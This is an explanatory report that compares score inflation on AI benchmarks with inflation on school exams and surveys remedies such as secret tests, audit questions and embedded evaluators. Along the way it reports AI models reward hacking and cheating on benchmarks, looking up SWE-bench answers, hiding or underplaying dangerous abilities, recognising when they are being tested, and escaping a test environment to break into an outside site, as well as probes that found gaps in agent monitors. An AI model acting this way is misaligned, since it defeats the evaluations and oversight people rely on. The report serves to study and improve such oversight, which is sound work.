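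Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and the possibility that a model might undermine human control. For AI research, it has one level for models that substantially speed up progress compared with the past and another for models that could do the work of a whole research team. The company also sets earlier alert points to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a level. Reaching an alert point has lighter consequences than reaching a level, which should make it easier to report, but the company still runs the tests and sets the alert points itself.

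### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into obligations. All three call for developers of the most advanced models to write down how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their framework, including how they set their thresholds, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU code must give regulators their framework and a safety report on each of their most advanced models.

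The EU code addresses weak elicitation most directly. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, to guard against models that hide their abilities, and in most cases to use independent evaluators. The two state laws leave more of this to the company.

None of the three sets a number that a model must stay below. A company chooses its own thresholds, and under SB 53 it can be fined for failing to do what it promised, so it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. Calvin criticised it as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models that the company uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. We would expect a company responding to this incentive to write a separate document, but doing so would also be sensible for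 a company that wanted to keep its voluntary goals more ambitious than the law.

### METR's review of the misalignment findings

METR's other review of the August report, published on 20 October, covered misalignment, the risk that a model might act against the people it works for. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved a method without changing any conclusions.

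Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

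Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are not yet any settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. She wants companies to publish the evidence behind their judgments about risk, because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they can't examine.

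After the October review, Anthropic's "low" rating therefore rests mostly on what its models can't do. The rating is only as reliable as the company's tests of dangerous capability, and the company benefits when its models score low on them. The argument also weakens with each more capable model.

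## Secret and changing tests as a remedy

Much of the score inflation in schools and in AI development has depended on somebody predicting the test, so an obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret or change them often. *Strategic Evaluation*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows mathematically that secrecy can give a developer a reason to improve skills that the evaluator has never thought of testing, but that this effect can wear off as the evaluator keeps using the test.

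### An evaluator and a developer

Truong and colleagues treat testing as a game with two players. *F* is the set of all tasks that matter to people, where a task can be a single question or a whole benchmark. Each task *f* has a social relevance, µ(*f*), which is roughly the chance that someone will need it, and the relevances add up to 1. The evaluator wants the model with the highest average score over *F*, weighted by relevance.

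The evaluator can't measure that average because it knows only some of the tasks in *F*. The developer also knows only some of them, possibly different ones. For example, a company's staff may have found a safety problem that no outside evaluator has heard of.

The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score the model. The developer sees the announcement and then builds a model. The evaluator makes any random choices its method requires and publishes the score. The developer cares only about this score.

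Suppose the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, and the developer builds the model that scores best on it, with no reason to care about anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the list leaves out relevant tasks, no way of scoring it can guarantee the best outcome. Any model without the top score could be excellent at a missing task that matters more than everything on the list put together. People would be better off with that model, but the developer would build a different one.

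This is a worst-case result. Training on the listed tasks may also improve performance on the missing ones, in which case publishing the list does little harm. The evaluator can't tell whether this will happen, though, without knowing which tasks are missing. The gaps in real tests can be large. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared public benchmarks with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found no questions on evading human oversight or on AI research, and only 31 on offensive hacking.

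### Scoring a model on one random task

Suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret. Once the model is finished, the evaluator draws one task at random and scores the model only on that task. The developer's best strategy is then to weight each task by how likely it thinks that task is to be drawn.

Secret tests work best when the developer overestimates the evaluator. Suppose 20 tasks matter equally and the evaluator has thought of only 4 of them. If the developer believes any of the 20 could come up, it will prepare for all of them, including the 16 that the evaluator could not have tested.

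Truong and colleagues define the loss as the difference in true average score between the best possible model and the one the developer builds. They prove that

loss ≤ 4*B* × distance between the developer's beliefs and real relevance.

*B* is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. The distance is half the sum, over all tasks, of the gap between the developer's probability for a task and its real relevance. It is 0 if the two agree completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

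The proof compares the developer's model with the ideal one. The developer chose its model because, given its beliefs, no other has a higher expected score. The ideal model can therefore be better only to the extent that those beliefs misjudge the two models' average scores. Each misjudgment is at most 2*B* times the distance between the beliefs and the truth, so the ideal model's advantage is at most 4*B* times that distance.

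If the developer thinks that 18 of the 20 tasks are equally likely and that the other two will never come up, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4*B*. If it knows that the evaluator tests only 4 of the tasks, the distance is 0.8 and the loss is at most 3.2*B*. The second limit is useless, because a model can't fall short by more than *B* on any task, and so can't fall short by more than *B* on average.

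The 4 is larger than necessary. A tighter calculation gives 2*B*, which halves the limit in the 18-task case to 0.2*B*. Even then, the average could be 20 points below the best possible on a 100-point scale.

### What each round gives away

A score based on one task is mostly luck. If a model passes about half of all tasks, a single task gives a score of 0 or 100, and the typical error is 50 points. Averaging over *k* tasks reduces the error to about 50/√*k*, so the evaluator would like to use many tasks.

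But Truong and colleagues assume that the developer sees the tasks after each round, much as Texas teachers did when the state published its old exams. The evaluator draws only from tasks it knows, so the developer gradually learns which parts of *F* the evaluator tests and can neglect the others.

They prove a limit for a developer that knows every task in *F* and starts with correct beliefs about relevance. After *t* rounds of *k* tasks it has seen *kt* tasks. Its new belief is a mixture of what it has seen and what it believed before, and what it has seen gets a weight of *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|), where |*F*| is the number of tasks in *F*. The distance from real relevance can't be greater than that weight, so

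loss ≤ 4*B* × *kt*/(*kt* + |*F*|).

If |*F*| is 900, the limit reaches *B* when the developer has seen 300 tasks, since 4 × 300/1,200 = 1, and it rules nothing out from then on.

| Tasks per round | Typical error in the score | Limit on the loss after 3 rounds | Rounds until the limit is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.01*B* | 300 |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.13*B* | 30 |
| 100 | 5 points | *B* | 3 |

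Using 100 tasks per test instead of 10 cuts the error by about two-thirds, but the guarantee runs out ten times as fast. With weekly tests of 100 tasks, it would last less than a month. Under the tighter calculation, it would last three times as long, until the developer has seen 900 tasks, but the trade-off is the same.

Real losses from the developer exploiting the test could be much smaller than this limit. They could also grow faster than the formula allows if its assumptions fail. The proof assumes that the developer gives its first guess as much weight as 900 observed tasks, and a developer that trusted the evidence more would learn the evaluator's habits sooner.

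### Changing what the test covers

New questions don't stop developers from optimising for a test if the questions are always of the same kind. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month to resist contamination. But as long as the mix of skills stays the same, developers can learn the mix without seeing a question twice. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators also have to change what they test.

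In the correction step, the evaluator looks for a neglected area before each round and moves a fraction ρ of the test's weight to tasks in and around it. The more the test neglects an area, the more likely the evaluator is to find it. Users' complaints could produce this pattern, since people run into failures in ordinary use and report the bad ones more often. The evaluator could also review its coverage by language or type of reasoning. If ρ is 0.1, about a tenth of the original bias is left after 22 rounds, plus some error from imprecise corrections. The developer still learns the test, but what it learns goes out of date as the weights change.

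Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of academic knowledge. They took 48 AI models' results on 13,542 questions and estimated that eight underlying skills explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. They built a pool of 400 tasks from these. The simulated evaluator was aware of only four of the skills, so it knew only the 90 tasks that needed none of the other four. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills, so putting more into one left less for the others.

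In a single round with a secret test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks built a model close to the best possible. When the evaluator published the tasks, the model fell short no matter how many there were, because they all came from the same four skills. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grew steadily, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. Publishing a lot and updating rarely was the worst combination, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default.

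In the researchers' round-by-round plots, the loss from leaks stayed below 0.01 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The formula would have allowed a loss dozens of times larger after ten rounds of 32 tasks. In the worst of the other settings they tried, the loss averaged about 0.04 or more per round over 200 rounds. The simulated developer behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the results check the mathematics but provide little evidence about real companies.

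Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which weights noise and lost quality equally. With 900 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and the pass-or-fail scoring above, it gives about 5 tasks. The typical error is then 22 points, too large for a customer to choose between two good models. The formula was only roughly right in their own simulation. At a slow correction rate it gave about 10 tasks when the best number was 3. At a faster rate it gave 12 when the best number was 34, though many other numbers did nearly as well.

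Correction may also be slow. HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. Nobody has yet measured ρ for a real evaluator.

### A developer that guesses well

Secrecy helps only if the developer is unsure what the evaluator will test. A company that has seen years of coding benchmarks can guess what the next one will look like without seeing any of its questions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Some evaluation platforms also serve as training platforms, and training tasks may closely resemble the questions in a held-out test.

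A developer's knowledge of what people need makes its beliefs more accurate, which reduces the loss, but its knowledge of the evaluator can do harm by letting it specialise. Truong and colleagues cite OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath as a sign that developers are well informed, but a company that pays for a test may also learn what is in it.

Keeping test questions secret doesn't fix a flawed scoring rule. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* gives the example of a model that always guesses, which gets more multiple-choice medical questions right than one that admits uncertainty but is worse at helping a doctor decide. A secret multiple-choice test rewards guessing as much as a public one.

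The theory also assumes that a high score is the developer's only reward. Companies also earn money from customers, who notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, so a published test may do less harm than the theory suggests. The assumption fails more seriously for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer that would prefer a low score has no reason to prepare for a random draw.

Repeated attempts weaken a random test too. In the earlier example, a model scores 60 on each of 20 skills and the pass mark is 80. Raising every skill to 80 takes 400 units of effort. If the evaluator tests one random skill, a developer that puts 100 units into five skills has a 25% chance of passing. If the developer can take the test ten times, with a new random skill each time, and report the best result, its chance is 94%. A secret test therefore also needs a limit on attempts, or a rule that the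 evaluator publishes the results of every attempt.

Even a test that nobody can predict may measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. In the main runs, language models made the companies' decisions. The study compared a model's score on each benchmark with how well that model served the customers whose needs were closest to the benchmark. Making all the benchmarks private reduced the gap between the two on 10 benchmarks and widened it on 3, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

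The gaps widened because the private questions weighted the skills slightly differently. The clinical benchmark mainly tested knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for reasoning, which the companies had worked on harder. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to clinicians.

The researchers chose the private weights, so the simulation can't show how often this happens to real benchmarks. In runs where companies followed fixed rules, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened when the researchers changed the benchmarks at the start. Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards.

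### Hidden checks in a school exam

Education researchers had already proposed a less drastic remedy. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, suggested mixing audit questions into the exam that counts while keeping most of it familiar. Pupils wouldn't know which questions were which.

Some audit questions would cover parts of the curriculum that the exam usually leaves out. Others would test a usual topic in an unusual way. A test-preparation book for Massachusetts, for example, told pupils to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem nearly always had whole-number answers. An audit question could use a triangle with sides of 2 and 3, where the memorised ratios would not help.

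This avoids several problems with a separate audit test such as NAEP. The same pupils take both sets of questions on the same day and try equally hard on both. A state also doesn't have to wait for the years and grades that NAEP covers.

It is hard to decide when to add the audit questions. If the state includes them from the first year, researchers can measure their difficulty before any coaching begins. But at that point nobody knows which shortcuts teachers will find, and teachers have time to get used to the audit questions too. If the state adds them after a few years, examiners can target the shortcuts schools use. But coaching may already have made the familiar questions easier by then, so there is no clean baseline, and the state may miss the large inflation that often happens early on. Researchers could still compare schools with each other. Koretz and Béguin also suggested changing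 the audit questions from year to year.

Koretz and Béguin thought it impractical to make the whole exam unpredictable, because examiners would have to write far more questions and they reuse some each year to put the results on the same scale. Audit questions also faced a political obstacle. Everyone in the system wanted scores to rise, and an audit could only leave the reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. Koretz and Béguin concluded that using audit questions would take a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the results.

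*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials, on maths exams in three grades where researchers had already found inflation. In many comparisons, the audit questions worked as intended. The gap between familiar and audit questions was related to school poverty and to whether a pupil had just missed the proficiency mark the year before, as one would expect if teachers had coached pupils near that mark. The researchers found nothing in other comparisons and said the design of audit questions needed more work.

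### Paying teachers by rank

Exams stay predictable because their results need to be comparable from one year to the next. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, proposed a way to set teachers' bonuses without that comparison. Their scheme compares each pupil with others who started the year at the same level in a similar class. They all take the same exam at the end of the year, and each pupil gets a percentile rank within the group. A teacher's bonus depends on the sum of her pupils' ranks. If a pupil does better than 80% of the group, the teacher gets credit for beating 80% of the teachers who taught similar children.

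A ranking needs no common scale, so the state can set a new exam every year, with no repeated questions and no fixed format. Teachers then have little to gain from studying past exams. Every pupil's rank counts, so teachers also have no reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark. The ranks can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more than they did five years ago. Barlevy and Neal would measure that with a separate test that has no consequences for anyone.

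They acknowledged that their scheme doesn't prevent cheating, and that teachers would still neglect qualities such as curiosity if the curriculum left them out.

Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2016) tried the pay formula in a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China. It worked better than bonuses based on a class's average score or average gain, and pupils throughout the class benefited. *Pay by Design*, their paper on the trial, reports a gain of 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations. The trial is good evidence that rank-based pay can work, but it doesn't show that changing the exam prevents score inflation, because it didn't compare familiar exams with new ones.

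An AI leaderboard could work in the same way, by ranking models on new questions each time and tracking progress with a separate, unpublicised test. But a ranking would not help decide whether a model is dangerous, because the best model would come first whether the whole group was weak or dangerous.

### Private tests of AI models

Some AI benchmarks already keep their questions secret. Dave and colleagues modelled their simulation on practice in 2024 and 2025, making 8 of its 13 benchmarks public, 3 partly private and 2 fully private. They credit ARC, a set of abstract puzzles published in 2019, with introducing the split between public and private questions.

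Developers can also keep an audit from their own training teams. Anthropic's separate audit in the blackmail case could expose the score inflation because nobody had trained the model on it. If a developer chose its training methods by their audit results, it would be optimising for the audit too.

Outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. OpenAI published its examples of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and anyone could compare them with the benchmark. If a private benchmark had as many faults, its users would have to trust the organisation running it, which may depend on fees from the companies it tests. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can make it harder to hold evaluators to account.

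*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) suggests publishing the procedure but not the questions in use. An evaluator could, for instance, describe who wrote the questions, how experts reviewed them and how many attempts each model had. This would make bias or sloppy work easier to detect, but outsiders couldn't spot mistakes in the answer key without seeing the questions. An evaluator could partly fix this by publishing questions once it had stopped using them, though that would show developers what kind of question it tends to ask.

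Testing a model can also reveal the test questions to its developer. Most outside evaluators don't have a copy of the model, so they send their questions to the developer's computers, where the company could record them. The company wouldn't receive the answers, but it could have its staff or a stronger model work them out. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator would find it hard to check whether the company had complied. With open-weight models, evaluators can avoid the problem by running them on their own machines.

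### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Another remedy is an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the on-site inspection used in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

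In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

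Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to a continuing arrangement of this kind. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators the same access as employees. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, though the auditor checks compliance with the law.

Embedded evaluators can look for things that test scores don't show. With access to the training environments, they could see how closely the training tasks resemble a benchmark, or whether a company ended a test of dangerous abilities early. They can also study records of agents' everyday work. A developer can't prepare a model for that as it could for a test, and the model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

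Under this arrangement, visitors may see the company's trade secrets or find something that leads to a lawsuit, and helping them takes up staff time. The public still has to rely on evaluators who have seen what it can't, so much depends on what they can publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every three months. They would let the company remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the missing parts mattered to their conclusions. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment show why the rule on removals matters. Under their proposal, serious problems that the company didn't fix would go to its board or another oversight body.

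## How far the comparison between school exams and AI tests holds

Many people who study AI tests compare them with school exams. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt warns that a worse model may simply have "crammed better for the test". He asks whether you would prefer a worse student who came better prepared or a better student who prepared less. Palladium's *Mesa-Optimization is Destroying Education* (2026) makes the reverse comparison, applying an idea from AI alignment research to American schools. The idea is that a system selected for good results may end up pursuing something that only happened to accompany those results.

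Education researchers have measured score inflation since about 1990 and have tried remedies in schools. Developers and regulators can learn from that experience where AI tests work like school exams, but where they work differently, a remedy that helped in classrooms may do nothing.

### What carries over

Score gains shrink on an audit test in both settings. In Texas, more than half of the fourth-grade reading gain on the state test did not appear on NAEP. On SWE-bench Multilingual, about 60% of the improvement between two Claude models disappeared when Cursor blocked access to the answers. The similarity of these figures is a coincidence. The 628 pooled state trends give a typical figure for American schools, whereas researchers examined particular AI benchmarks because something seemed wrong with them, so those cases may not be typical.

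Scores are also inflated for partly different reasons in the two cases. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes researchers who wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths questions. Several models scored as much as 10 percent higher on GSM8K than on the new problems, apparently because they had seen its questions, or very similar ones, in training. When Koretz and colleagues made a similar check in their anonymous school district, pupils did about as well on the new questions as on the official ones. Unlike the pupils, who had learned the kind of test, the models may also have learned the questions themselves.

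In both settings, people focus their effort on the content they can predict. Texas teachers studied old exams, and companies on Chatbot Arena collected visitors' questions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists coaching and questions becoming known in advance among the problems long known from testing people, and argues that AI makes them worse. A model can learn to use phrases such as "I may be wrong" without getting any better at judging when it is wrong.

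A cut-off changes where effort goes, though an AI company has only one model to improve, so it can choose between skills but not between pupils. A leaderboard has no pass mark, but it creates a similar incentive because a model only has to beat the one above it to move up. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) works out what happens when developers compete for rank in this way.

Suppose developer A's model would score 80 on a benchmark without special preparation, and developer B's would score 79. Each extra point costs $1 million, and first place is worth $10 million. If neither prepares, B can take the lead for $2 million, and A can then take it back for the same amount. A could end the contest by spending $9 million, because B would then have to spend $11 million to win, more than first place is worth. But once B gives up, A would rather have spent nothing, and if A spends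 nothing, B has a reason to start again. Whatever the two spend, at least one of them would do better by changing its spending, so the game has no stable outcome (no Nash equilibrium). Chen and colleagues prove that benchmarks as people run them now generally have no stable outcome.

Some tools for checking exams also work on AI tests. Exam boards look for faulty questions by checking whether strong pupils get them wrong as often as weak ones. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that when similar statistics flagged a question in an AI benchmark, it was faulty up to 84% of the time. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each suspect problem in SWE-bench Verified, so a quick way to choose which problems to review would save reviewers time.

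### Where pupils and models differ

| | School exams | AI tests | What this means for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | A few hours a week | Millions of generated tasks | Scores can inflate further, at less cost to other skills |
| Attempts | One pupil, few sittings | Many versions, many runs | A published best score may be partly luck, but auditors can rerun tests |
| Who finds the shortcuts | Mostly teachers | Staff or the model itself | Rules for staff are not enough |
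| Knowing it is a test | Always, with little harm | Sometimes, and it can spoil a test of conduct | A pass may say little about ordinary use |
| Result wanted | High | High, but often low on tests for dangerous abilities | Some audits must look for hidden ability |
| Effect of practice | Adds knowledge and habits | Changes the whole model | Practice may carry over better or worse |

Teachers have limited time, which curbs score inflation. Developers have limited budgets too, but they can give a model far more practice. Anthropic's largest set of scenarios similar to its blackmail test had about 85 million tokens, or very roughly 64 million words. A pupil reading 250 words a minute for six hours a day would need nearly four school years to finish it.

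Limited time also causes much of the harm in schools, because test practice takes hours away from other learning. A developer with plenty of computing power might train a model for a benchmark while neglecting little else, so its customers would mainly lose an accurate score. On a safety test, however, an accurate score may be the only thing that would have stopped a release.

Pupils sit the state exam under their own names, whereas a company can test many versions of a model privately and discard any of them. Meta had 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in a single month. The closest equivalent in schools was choosing whose results counted, as when Texas high schools moved weak pupils into special education. That harmed those pupils' education, while discarding a version of a model harms only the people who rely on the ranking.

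Auditors can test an AI model, change the conditions and test it again without the first attempt affecting the second, but a child who sits the same test twice has had some practice the second time.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* describes a check that would make no sense with children. One copy of a model passes a question to another copy, either as completely as possible or in several damaged versions with parts missing, rewritten or mixed with irrelevant material. The damaged versions shouldn't produce better answers, so when they do, the fragments may have triggered recall of something in the model's training data. Several models did give better answers to damaged versions, to different degrees. But the experiment used only 100 questions and tried several settings, so some of the gains could be due to chance.

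An auditor can even coach a copy of the model before testing it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same practice material for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on it. Without this step, any two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order about 76% of the time on average. With it, the figure rose to about 88%, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from differences in how well each model was prepared for each test.

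Equal preparation should also weaken the incentive to cram, because the easiest points have already been gained. In a case study by Chen and colleagues, after 3,000 steps of training by the evaluator, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. In the example of A and B, each extra point would cost far more than $1 million, so B wouldn't cram.

This remedy has practical limits. Zhang's models were small (14 billion parameters at most), and an evaluator must train a model to prepare it, which is difficult when the company keeps the weights private. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also points out that practising on different training sets can give quite different results for the same model. MMLU's own training questions, for instance, focus on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

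Gasser and colleagues say AI is unusual because "nothing stands between evaluation and the model's adaptation to game it". In a school, a teacher has to study the exam and change the lessons, and people often ignore obvious ways to raise a score. In AI, Gasser and colleagues argue, benchmarks feed directly into the reward that a model learns to maximise, so nobody needs to understand the test.

Poolside's Laguna fits this description, because nobody told it to search a project's history for the answers to SWE-bench Pro. But Meta's staff decided which version of Maverick to send to Arena, and Anthropic's researchers chose to train on scenarios like the blackmail test. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training language models, developers use benchmark numbers to choose their mix of training data and which version to release. So people still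 do much of the adapting. Gasser and colleagues also write that models adapt "while they are being evaluated", but a finished model usually learns nothing lasting from taking a test, so this is true only if the developer trains on the test or something like it.

Pupils always know when they are sitting an exam, which does little harm because exams measure what they can do at their best. An AI knowing that it is being tested matters more when the test is meant to measure normal behaviour, as in Anthropic's blackmail test. A school inspection is a closer comparison for such tests, since a class may behave well because an inspector is present.

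Schools nearly always want high scores. The main exception is a system that rewards growth, in which a school gains from a low starting score. A developer whose model is tested against a threshold for weapons-related abilities may prefer a low score on every test. An outside evaluator auditing the result therefore has to try harder than the developer did to bring out the ability, and the warning sign is a higher score on the audit rather than a lower one, as in schools.

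Finally, a pupil who spends a month on past papers learns some facts and habits but remains much the same learner. Training a model adjusts weights that it uses for everything, so the effects can spread further. Training Claude on a small set of advice about other people's dilemmas improved its own conduct as an agent, on the audit as well as the target tests. But Anthropic thought that training on test-like scenarios had probably made Sonnet 4.5 quicker to suspect it was being tested, which was not the aim. Developers can't predict from research on schools how far a particular kind of training will carry over, so they have to measure it each time.

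### What comes nearest to NAEP

No AI test combines NAEP's independence, its breadth and its lack of consequences for the schools it tested.

METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete is probably the best known candidate. METR is independent of the developers and has applied the measure to many generations of models, but it has become much less precise as models have improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent doubling could be noise.

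Reward hacking adds to the problem. According to *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, METR's estimate of 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol rises to 71 if METR excludes the model's attempts to cheat, and to more than 270 if it counts them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Lee adds that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, like those in most benchmarks but unlike much real work. Because METR's tests are so similar to the benchmarks they audit, they will miss some of the score inflation. Good results also bring companies publicity, so the stakes are higher than NAEP's.

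First Proof is closer to NAEP in its independence. *BYOB* recounts that in 2026, 11 leading mathematicians set ten research problems from their own unpublished work. No model could have seen the answers in training. But ten problems give only a rough score, few people can mark the answers, and nobody can reuse the problems once the solutions are public.

An AI version of NAEP could leave out the names of models, as NAEP leaves out the names of schools. An outside body could test all the leading models on private tasks and publish only their average, next to their average on public benchmarks, so no single company would gain much by preparing for it. The result wouldn't help a customer choose a model, but it would give a general idea of how much benchmark scores overstate ability.

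Doing without outside tests could be worse than teaching to them. According to Palladium, a 2025 report at the University of California, San Diego found that about one in eight new students tested below high-school level in maths. Students in the lowest remedial course had averaged an A-minus in high-school maths. The university had stopped using standardised tests to assess applicants, so it relied more on grades that teachers gave their own pupils. The figures show how little those grades could indicate about a student's maths, though data from one university can't establish that dropping the tests caused the problem.

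A commenter on the forum post *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"* argued that the real problem is teachers evaluating their own work, and that independent testing would solve it. When a developer writes, runs and marks its own test for dangerous abilities, the result is more like a teacher's grade than a state exam. Phelps blamed lax security for score inflation in schools. That explanation was doubtful for Texas, but many AI tests do have lax security.

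### Teaching to a good test

Language teachers use "washback" to mean a test's effects on teaching and learning, which can be good or bad. Tran (2025), in *What Can Teachers Learn From 35 Washback Studies?*, gives the example that students who know a course ends with a speaking exam are likely to practise speaking.

TOEFL, an English test for people who speak other languages, was changed to include speaking tasks. *The Impact of Changes in the TOEFL Exam on Teaching* (Wall and Horak, 2011) followed teachers of preparation courses in Europe before and after the change. A year after the new test arrived, the three teachers observed were paying considerably more attention to speaking and to combining skills. The new coursebooks no longer treated grammar as a separate subject. Teaching methods changed less, and some teachers changed more than others. The sample was very small, and the study looked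 at lessons rather than at how well the students spoke.

The psychologist Samuel Messick, quoted in *Washback in language assessment*, advised test-makers to "seek validity by design as a likely basis for washback". In other words, a test that measures the skill properly is likely to encourage good teaching.

Some AI benchmarks have worked this way. In ImageNet, programs had to identify what was in a photograph, and in 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat the other entries. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the deep learning revolution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a 2024 Nobel Prize, shared by John Jumper of Google DeepMind, as the first for research driven by benchmarks. Jumper's team had competed in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet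 published. Biologists need predictions of this kind, so preparing for the contest meant getting better at making them.

Teaching to a test is a good idea if the test covers nearly all of the property, or if practising for the test is practising the property. A typing test meets both conditions. SWE-bench partly meets the second, because fixing new bugs is practice at programming, though looking up the fixes isn't. Anthropic's audit showed that the blackmail test met neither condition.

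These conditions also complicate Hardt's question about the two students. A company that wants a job done tomorrow may sensibly prefer the better-prepared model if the test resembles the job. *Leaderboard Incentives* leaves this case out by assuming that work on a benchmark raises the score without improving the underlying ability.

People can easily be too confident that a test is good enough to teach to. Koretz objected in Education Week that an exam matched to the standards still samples only part of them, though many people see the matching as insurance against score inflation. He described a school principal who angrily denounced critics of teaching to the test. AI developers have a similar difficulty. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) wrote, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," meaning that developers are better at raising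 scores than at creating tests worth raising them on.

### Whether a test can last

Hardt thinks that current AI benchmarks are in trouble, and so do Gasser and colleagues, but they disagree about how far anyone can repair them. Gasser and colleagues say that every measure decays under enough pressure. They want each major test to expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. They also want a standing review to check for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly reach the top, leading models with similar scores, and gains that don't appear in real use.

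Hardt is more hopeful. In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, he points out that ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade despite fierce competition. His work with Chen and Zhang aims to prove that a benchmark doesn't have to reward cramming, at least if the evaluator prepares every model equally.

The evidence on speed favours Gasser's expiry dates, though they would have to be short. When the anonymous school district Koretz studied switched to a new test, scores took a few years to recover. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than five months.

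The two papers also differ on how many measures people need. Gasser and colleagues want several, because a gain in one area doesn't reliably predict a gain in another and a single score hides the trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues found that after equal preparation, one underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. But their 24 benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, language and reasoning. None measured honesty or willingness to cause harm, so the result doesn't show that a single score would be enough to assess safety.

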